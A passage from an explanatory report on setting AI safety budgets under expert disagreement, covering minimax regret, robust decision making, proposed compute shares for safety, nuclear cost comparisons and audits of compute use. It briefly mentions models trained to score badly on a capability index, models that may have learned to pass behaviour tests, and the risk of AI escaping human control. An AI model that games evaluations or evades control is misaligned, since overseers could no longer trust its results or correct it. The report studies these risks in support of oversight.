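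where *w*(*c*, *s*) is the welfare from choosing *c* when the true state of the world is *s*, and *d* ranges over the same options as *c*. In the worked case, each state is one camp being right. The regrets in billions of dollars are:

| Safety share | If 0.1% is right | If 1% is right | If 10% is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 3,670 | 3,670 |
| 5% | 40 | 50 | 2,720 | 2,720 |
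| 20% | 170 | 0 | 870 | 870 |
| 33% | 290 | 30 | 0 | 290 |

The rule picks 33%. The answer is the same whether outcomes are measured as total costs or net gains, because regret compares options only within the same state.

Manski favours minimax regret for climate policy because it needs no subjective probabilities and is less conservative than maxmin. The result still depends heavily on the extreme estimates. If the highest camp put the probability at 2% instead of 10%, the largest regrets would become $470, $320, $170 and $290 billion, and a 20% budget would minimise the largest regret. The choice switches from 20% to 33% when the highest estimate rises above about 4.2%. Whoever decides which experts' estimates to use can therefore decide the budget.

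Sceptics have much less influence than worried experts because overspending can waste at most $330 billion in the worked case, while underspending can lose trillions. Adding a camp certain there is no risk would raise the 4.2% threshold only to 4.6%.

Dominitz and Manski suggest a way to give an estimate partial weight instead of fully admitting or excluding it. Each state gets a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker multiplies the regret in that state by it. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to one. If the lowest and middle camps have full membership, the best share is 33% when the highest camp's membership is above one third, 20% when it is between one sixteenth and one third, and 5% when it is below one sixteenth. A committee would only have to agree on which of these ranges the highest camp's membership falls in. But Dominitz and Manski have no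 established procedure for setting the degrees, and they plan to study how real decision-makers would do it.

The choice under minimax regret can also depend on options that the rule doesn't pick. Suppose the highest camp's estimate is 3%. With all four shares available, the rule picks 20%. If a law then ruled out 0% and 5% by requiring a share of at least 20%, the rule would pick 33%. The lowest camp's best available choice would now be 20%, so spending 33% would cause less regret if that camp were right.

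When only two budgets remain, the rule picks the larger one if the midpoint between the lowest and highest probabilities is above the break-even probability. Here the midpoint is 1.55% and the break-even is 1.3%, so the rule picks the larger budget. Dominitz and Manski give a version of this result for a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively.

Many decision theorists consider this sensitivity irrational. Dominitz and Manski reply to criticism of this kind that they want to help people make actual decisions, and see no value in consistency across hypothetical ones for its own sake. Their defence is fair when the list of options is fixed, but weaker for a safety budget, because the officials who draw up the list may have a preferred answer.

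### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts from candidate plans rather than a formula. Analysts test the plans against many possible futures, find out where each one fails, and use the failures to design a better plan. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of AI, preferring policies that work across a range of risk estimates.

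A small version for the worked case could use nine futures. Any of the three camps may be right, and in each case safety spending may remove 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times as much risk as assumed. Suppose a plan passes in a future if its regret there is at most $200 billion.

| Plan | Futures passed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 of 9 | The highest camp is right, or the middle camp is right and spending is very effective |
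| 5% | 6 of 9 | The highest camp is right |
| 20% | 6 of 9 | The highest camp is right |
| 33% | 6 of 9 | The lowest camp is right |
| 33% for two years, then adjust | 9 of 9 | Never, if the evidence arrives |

The last plan is meant to address the failure of the fixed 33% share. If research reveals the true future after two years, and costs and benefits build up evenly over the decade, the plan's largest regret is $62 billion, compared with $310 billion for keeping the share at 33%. If the evidence does not arrive, the share stays at 33% and can fail in the same way as the fixed plan.

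Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether such methods implicitly rely on the probabilities they are meant to avoid. Counting futures does, because the result depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst adds three futures in which the probability of catastrophe is 5%, the fixed 33% share passes in 9 of 12 and the 20% share in 7. If the three added futures have a probability of 0.2% instead, the 20% share passes in 9 and the 33% share in 6. An analyst can avoid this by reporting where each plan fails without counting, but the decision-maker must then judge which failures matter most.

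Mogensen and Thorstad also question why a decision-maker should accept a plan that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. The passing mark is hard to justify in the worked case. If it were set at $350 billion, the fixed 33% share would pass in all nine futures, and there would be no reason to design the adjustable plan.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental policy has a less formal answer to uncertainty, the precautionary principle. In its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted a version of this form in the 1992 Rio Declaration. In its strong form, nobody may go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown it is safe.

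Under the weak form, disagreement among experts does not justify spending nothing. The weak form does not set a budget, because deciding whether a measure is cost-effective takes some judgement about the probability. No budget in the worked case satisfies the strong form, since even a 33% share leaves 60% of the risk. Developers would have to stop until they had much better safeguards. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form can forbid every course of action, including precaution itself. Stopping AI development might also lead to deaths, for example by delaying new medicines.

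Dominitz and Manski interpret the principle formally. They add a residual state for possibilities that nobody has described, with its own degree of membership and with limits on how much better one option could be than another. Suppose the sceptic must choose between a 0% and a 20% safety share. On the known possibilities, 0% is better by $116 billion on average. In the residual state, suppose 20% would be better by between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Maximising weighted welfare then favours 20% if the residual state's membership is above about 12%, and 0% if it is below about 1%. Between those values, neither option is clearly better.

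This supports precaution only if unpleasant surprises make safety spending more valuable. That seems likely, but safety research can also speed up dangerous capabilities. If the 20% share might turn out worse than nothing in the residual state, no degree of membership can guarantee that it is the better choice.

### Plans that people later abandon

Rules that respond to ambiguity can lead people to make plans they later reject. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. One bet pays on red or yellow, the other on black or yellow. Under maxmin, a player chooses black or yellow, which has a two-thirds chance of winning whatever the mix.

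Now suppose the player learns that the ball is not yellow. If the player updates the odds for each possible mix, red has at least a one-third chance, while black might have none, so the player wants to switch to the other bet. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won, so the player could have foreseen wanting to switch in the only case where the choice matters. A laboratory that used maxmin to plan its safety spending might also abandon the plan after a test result it had known was possible.

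One remedy is to choose a complete plan in advance, including how the budget will respond to each result, and keep to it. Dominitz and Manski take this approach when they apply minimax regret to data, but acknowledge that it is controversial when nothing forces the decision-maker to commit. Another remedy is to restrict the set of probabilities. In 2003 Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that maxmin stays consistent for certain sets if information arrives in a fixed order. AI developers can't count on that, since they don't know which dangerous ability will appear first. Averaging avoids the problem if people update their weights by the usual rules of probability.

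### Which rule for which decision-maker

Changing the weights or the highest estimate shows how the rules differ in practice:

| Rule | Equal weights, highest estimate 10% | Weights 90, 9 and 1%, highest estimate 10% | Equal weights, highest estimate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 33% | 0% | 20% |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, *α* = 0.3 | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| Minimax regret | 33% | 33% | 20% |
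| Maxmin on total cost | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Averaging suits a philanthropic funder that spends its own money and can state its own beliefs, because no one else has to accept its weights. If the funder distrusts those weights, it can use the smooth model to decide how much caution to add. Either way, it should judge its grants by their effect on the total outcome, since requiring each grant to do good could leave it funding nothing.

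A laboratory's managers can change spending within months and often see test results before outsiders do. Robust decision making can use both advantages to produce plans that respond to evidence. But when managers test a plan against possible futures, they have to include the public's losses, because a plan that protects only the company could pass in every future and still spend far too little on safety.

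Maxmin is most useful where protection is cheap and the worst outcome would be permanent. A regulator might use it to decide whether developers must test a model before release. It is less suitable for a ten-year budget, where a single extreme estimate could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

A government answers to citizens in every camp, and no set of weights will satisfy them all. Minimax regret lets it show each camp what the chosen budget would cost if that camp were right. With a 33% share, the camp with the lowest estimate can see that it might be paying $290 billion for very little, and the camp with the highest estimate can see that a 20% share might cost $870 billion more than it saves. The government should decide which estimates and options to include before anyone calculates the table, because afterwards each side will know which ones help its case.

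## Turning the estimate into a binding share of compute or money

A developer or government that has chosen a safety budget has to state it in a form that others can check. Outsiders had no way to check OpenAI's 20% pledge of 2023. People have since proposed larger and more detailed commitments, although none of the shares below is derived from a probability of catastrophe.

### Three proposed shares

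In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and a large group of co-authors called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that the work was neglected, since only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. This neglect is a good reason to spend more, but it does not show that the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. Ethical use also covers problems such as biased decisions, so less than a third might go to preventing catastrophes.

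*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule with two minimums. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project and aims mainly to slow AI development. The figures are examples, and the government would adjust them as it measured how capable models were becoming.

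These two proposals require similar amounts of safety compute but leave very different amounts for capability research. In the AI Futures Project's invented disclosure, research takes 68% of a company's compute, including 64% for capability research. If Bengio's one-third share applied to research compute, safety research would get about 23% of the company's total, close to the 25% in the AI Futures Project's proposal. Capability research would be left with 45% under Bengio's rule and at most 5% under the AI Futures Project's.

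The third proposal is a post on the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026). It calls for companies to promise at least 25% of their compute to safety once AI reaches a given level of capability, with the minimum rising after that. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

The threshold of 205 comes from a comparison with Chernobyl. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of that estimate scored 169. ptd assumes that the danger doubles with every 5 points, which it calls a heavily simplified assumption. A model that scored 205 would then be about 150 times as dangerous as one that scored 169, and the worst attack would cost about as much as Chernobyl. According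 to ptd, nuclear plants often spend 20 to 30% of their capital costs on safety, and the 25% is the midpoint of that range.

### Checking the nuclear figure

Detailed studies of nuclear costs do not settle whether 25% is right, because they measure other things. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) collects several American estimates:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
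| Rise in plant costs caused by new regulation, late 1960s to mid-1970s | 176% |
| Part of the rise in construction costs from 1976 to 1988 caused by regulation | At least 30% |
| Extra cost of changes required after Three Mile Island | 10% on labour, 15% on materials |
| Quality control as a share of the cost of concrete | 23% |
| Quality control as a share of the cost of structural steel | 41% |

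These figures differ widely when converted into shares of a plant's total cost. If regulation raised costs by 176%, it accounted for 64% of the final cost. The changes after Three Mile Island made up 9 to 13% of the new total for labour and materials. The 30% figure from *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is a share of the cost increase, so it would be 15% of the final cost if costs had doubled and 22.5% if they had quadrupled. ptd's 25% is within the range of these estimates, but so are 10% and 60%.

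Safety costs are also hard to identify. A containment building exists to hold in radioactive material after an accident, yet Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety regulation explained only part of the rise in its cost. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the effects of regulation are difficult to separate from those of poor management and design decisions.

Even an exact figure would be a poor guide to the right amount, because nobody knows whether the nuclear industry's safety spending was cost-effective. According to IFP, some nuclear-grade components cost 50 times as much as ordinary industrial ones. The extra money often pays for testing and paperwork rather than a better component. The amount spent also depends on the year. The American Action Forum, another think tank, reports that American nuclear plants' capital spending on regulation rose from $629 million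 in 2006 to $2 billion in 2015.

Most nuclear safety money pays for equipment and checks that engineers already understand. The closest equivalent in AI is monitoring, not research. Constantin (2026) reports that a new safety monitoring system at OpenAI adds about 20% compute overhead. If a developer had that overhead on all its compute, monitoring would take a sixth of the total. The developer would meet two thirds of a 25% floor before doing any safety research.

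The worked case is a better test of a 25% share because it accounts for how much risk the spending removes. On the exponential curve fitted earlier, 25% would remove about 34% of the risk. The middle camp would gain about $95 billion, almost as much as from its preferred 20%. The camp with the highest risk estimate would gain $3.2 trillion, and the camp with the lowest would lose $216 billion. Whether a 25% share is worth the money therefore depends on the risk estimate, and the cost of nuclear plants doesn't show which estimate is right.

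### Four forms of commitment

A commitment can set a fixed share for safety, a share that rises with capability, a cap on capability research or a ceiling on risk.

| Form | What people must be able to measure | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Safety work and the total | The danger and the budget grow at different rates |
| Rising share | Also capability, in a way that tracks danger | Scores miss the danger, or jump past several steps |
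| Cap on capability research | Capability work and all compute | Growth in compute wears it away |
| Ceiling on risk | The risk itself | Assessors disagree as much as the camps do |

A fixed share is the simplest commitment to write and audit. However, if a company's compute doubles every six months, the compute in a 25% share grows sixteenfold in two years. The supply of experienced safety researchers grows far more slowly, so the company could meet its commitment by setting aside chips that nobody has time to use well.

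The share can start small and grow with the danger. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes company policies that already work this way for security, requiring stronger protection at certain levels of capability. To rise steadily from 6% at an index score of 169 to 25% at 205, the share would have to grow by about half a percentage point for each point on the index. Making the whole increase at 205 would leave no time to hire. Developers might train models to do badly on the index, though keeping some of the tests private makes this harder. The index might also miss a dangerous ability.

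The nuclear industry's history is a reason to publish the whole schedule in advance. American regulators often changed their rules while plants were under construction, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

Larsen and Dean propose a cap that would limit capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. Growth in total compute would soon offset a fixed cap. If capability research falls from 64% to 15% of compute, and total compute doubles every six months, capability research is back to its original amount of compute in about 12.5 months.

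A cap also does not determine where the freed compute goes. In Larsen and Dean's example of a slower company, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of compute. Customers receive 32 percentage points more, while research that does not advance capability receives only 7 more. That research's share of all research compute still rises from 6% to 37%, mostly because capability research shrinks so much.

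Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would cap risk, for example by allowing a company to create at most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each month. A company could then develop stronger models quickly if it had good evidence that they were safe, and it would gain from using safer but less efficient methods. But they warn that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this rule more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

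The level of the ceiling is easy to misjudge. A 1% risk every month adds up to 11% in a year and 70% in ten years. In the worked case, even the camp with the highest estimate puts the risk below 0.1% a month, so a 1% ceiling would require no safety spending. A much lower ceiling would do little to resolve the dispute, because an assessor from the camp with the lowest estimate might approve a model that an assessor from the highest would stop. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may have taught the models to pass those tests. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence before anyone tries to certify that a risk is acceptable.

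### Who should give up the compute

More compute for safety research means less for customers or for capability research. Gan uses an allocation model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, over the same 18 months of development as before, from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts. At full speed, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and total compute doubles every six months. The regulator in the model wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe, but customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late.

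Taking compute from customers does not delay new models, while each percentage point taken from capability research delays completion by about 0.11 months. The delay gives researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to each earlier model. On balance, a point taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers.

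The delay has a cost for customers too. They wait longer for better models, and also for the compute that capability research no longer needs once it has reached its goal. The size of this cost depends on how much of that freed compute could serve them. For one more percentage point of safety compute, starting from a 14.8% safety share, Gan's figures give:

| | From customers | From capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | From capability research, if they can use none of it |
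|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Customer services lost | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
| Hazard removed per 1% of services | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

Cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Gan's funding threshold is the point at which 63.5% of all compute could serve customers at the end. Above it, customers are the better source of the extra compute and should give up all of it. Below it, capability research is the better source and should give up some as well.

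The threshold depends a good deal on the assumptions. If each extra unit of compute loses value to customers faster than Gan assumes, taking more from them does increasing harm, and capability research should contribute in every case. Larger sacrifices have the same effect. Once customers give up about 30% of their services, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking more from customers, even if customers could use everything that research frees.

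Capability research's starting share of compute also matters, since a company that does a lot of research loses little time by giving up one percentage point. Gan finds that when that share is above 64%, the extra safety compute should come from capability research, however much compute customers could use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from research. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

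### Spending early

The timing of safety research makes a large difference in Gan's model. The first row below is full speed, which doesn't reduce services to customers. The other three rules each reduce services by 11.5%, and none noticeably delays a new model.

| Safety share of all compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
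| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

Knowledge protects only against later hazard, so it helps much more if gained early than near the end. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted to safety early, because there is less of it and the models that run on it are weaker.

These probabilities depend on the risks that Gan assumes, which come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The best of these rules reduces a full-speed risk of 25% to 14%, and one of 10% to about 5%. The lowest camp's 0.1% would fall to about 0.05% if it shrank in the same proportion. Giving up 11.5% of services might be well worth it to remove 24 percentage points of risk, but not to remove 0.05 percentage points. Gan's regulator takes the size of the sacrifice as given, so the model helps to decide who should make it and when, but not how large it should be.

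Gan advises starting with a high share and lowering it, which seems to conflict with ptd's proposal to start low and raise the share as capability grows. Gan's result depends on the danger ending after 18 months and on researchers learning as much from weak models as from strong ones. If better models made safety research more than about three times as productive, raising its share over time relative to the share for customers could be better. The proposals also cover different periods, since Gan's model starts only when AI can automate coding. A developer could raise the share gradually until then, which would give it time to hire, and reach the peak just as AI began to speed up its own development.

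### Committing before anyone knows how well the research works

A regulator may have to fix a share before knowing how productive safety research is. Gan tests this case with 13 versions of how safety research works. They differ in how productive it is, whether its results still apply to stronger models, whether it also advances capability, and whether danger continues after the 18 months. The regulator chooses the constant set of shares with the smallest worst-case regret across the versions (minimax regret). Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the set that would be best if the true version were known.

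In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, the regret is at most 0.15 percentage points. In these versions, a given set of shares costs customers the same whether the research succeeds or fails, so the regulator knows in advance which sets keep that cost within its limit. The best of those sets is also nearly the same in all ten versions.

If safety work advances capability, the largest regret is 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed compute. Capability arrives sooner and customers lose less, so a better-informed regulator would have used the slack for more safety research. The regulator could avoid all of this regret by learning in advance whether safety work has this side effect, but learning whether the research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it. This is a reason to study the side effects of safety research before fixing a share.

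Regret can be small even when the risk is large. In one version where danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen shares leave a 99% chance of catastrophe, and no affordable set does much better. The test also holds the underlying danger and the size of the sacrifice fixed. It therefore supports committing early despite doubts about safety research, but it does not help the camps in the worked case, who disagree about the danger.

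### Auditing the use of compute

Each of these commitments needs reliable records, which developers do not yet keep in enough detail. Gan points out that Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent auditors and oversight by a board committee but does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

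Larsen and Dean describe how audited disclosure could work:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also logs the code and data.
2. It converts different chips into a common unit, estimates how many were idle, and sorts the jobs with the help of AI and human reviewers, who count mixed work as capability research.
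3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capability research. It picks these at random, and projects that use more compute are more likely to appear.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

According to Lifland, the auditor has to establish that the compute it can see matches the reported use and that there is no compute it cannot see. A report can therefore be wrong because the company put work in the wrong category or because work is missing from the logs.

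The random sample helps with the first problem. If a tenth of the compute that a company reports as non-capability research is really capability research, a sample of 30 projects has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a fiftieth is, the chance falls to 45%. A reader still has to recognise that the project is mislabelled.

Larsen and Dean do not think the basic procedure could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they believe auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% for capability research might really be using 21%. That would still be far below 64%, so auditors could confirm a large cut, but not an increase in a company's safety share from 4% to 8%.

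False reports also need consequences. Larsen and Dean would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and then move them into financial disclosures or new regulation, where misreporting would bring serious liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully.

### Relabelling, waste and rivals

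Developers might relabel capability research as safety research to meet a quota. To prevent this, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish the code and results of research that counts toward the quota, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety quota to improve its products would then be helping its competitors. The main drawback is that some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as new ways around a model's safeguards. Relabelling becomes easier as a regulator allows more exceptions for such work.

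A quota can also lead to waste. The invented laboratory described earlier has 200 safety researchers, 800 capability researchers and $2 billion of research compute. Safety research gets 6% of the compute, or about $0.6 million per safety researcher. A 25% quota would raise that to $2.5 million, more than the $1.9 million left for each capability researcher. If the safety researchers had no good use for the extra compute, they might run large experiments just to reach the quota.

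Safety compute taken from capability research would slow that research even if it were wasted, but a cap on capability compute would do so with less waste, because customers could use the chips. A better remedy for waste is to set the quota in money, so that the laboratory can hire people instead of running more chips. The commitment could also let a developer save unused compute for a later year or give it to outside researchers. Saving is useful only up to a point, because Gan's results suggest that safety research is worth most when it is done early.

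Developers' most common objection is competition. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race between companies and countries may be incompatible with safety. The strength of this objection depends on where the safety compute comes from. The AI Futures Project assumes that a rival needs about a year to catch up with the leader, and a 15% cap on capability research would delay the leader by about a year, so a leader that adopted the cap alone could lose its whole lead. Taking the compute from customers instead would avoid the delay but reduce revenue, which Gan's model leaves out.

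Developers sometimes slow down without waiting for their rivals. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. The companies made these decisions themselves and could reverse them at any time.

A rule that binds every American developer would keep them from losing ground to each other, but not to developers in other countries. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. This would reduce the loss of ground but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese developers also do their own research. Audited disclosure could make an international agreement easier, because each side could check that the other was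 keeping to it.

### A checklist for judging a commitment

1. What is the share a share of? The commitment should name the total and include compute that the developer buys later.
2. Which work counts? Monitoring, safeguard classifiers and research that also advances capability should each have a separate figure.
3. Who gives up the compute? If the commitment does not specify this, the developer can take it from whichever use costs it least, which may not be the one that reduces the risk most.
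4. When does the share change? Any trigger should be observable, and should come early enough for the developer to hire people and finish the work.
5. What would lower the share, and what would raise it? Both sceptics and worried experts should be able to name a result that would change it.
6. Can an auditor see all the compute, and is the likely error smaller than the change that the developer has promised?
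7. What happens to money or compute that safety researchers cannot use well?
8. Does the commitment still apply if a rival refuses to make one? If it lapses, the text should specify what the rival has to do and who decides whether it has done it.
9. What does the developer lose by breaking the commitment? If it can quietly drop the commitment at no cost, outsiders should treat the share as a forecast of its spending.
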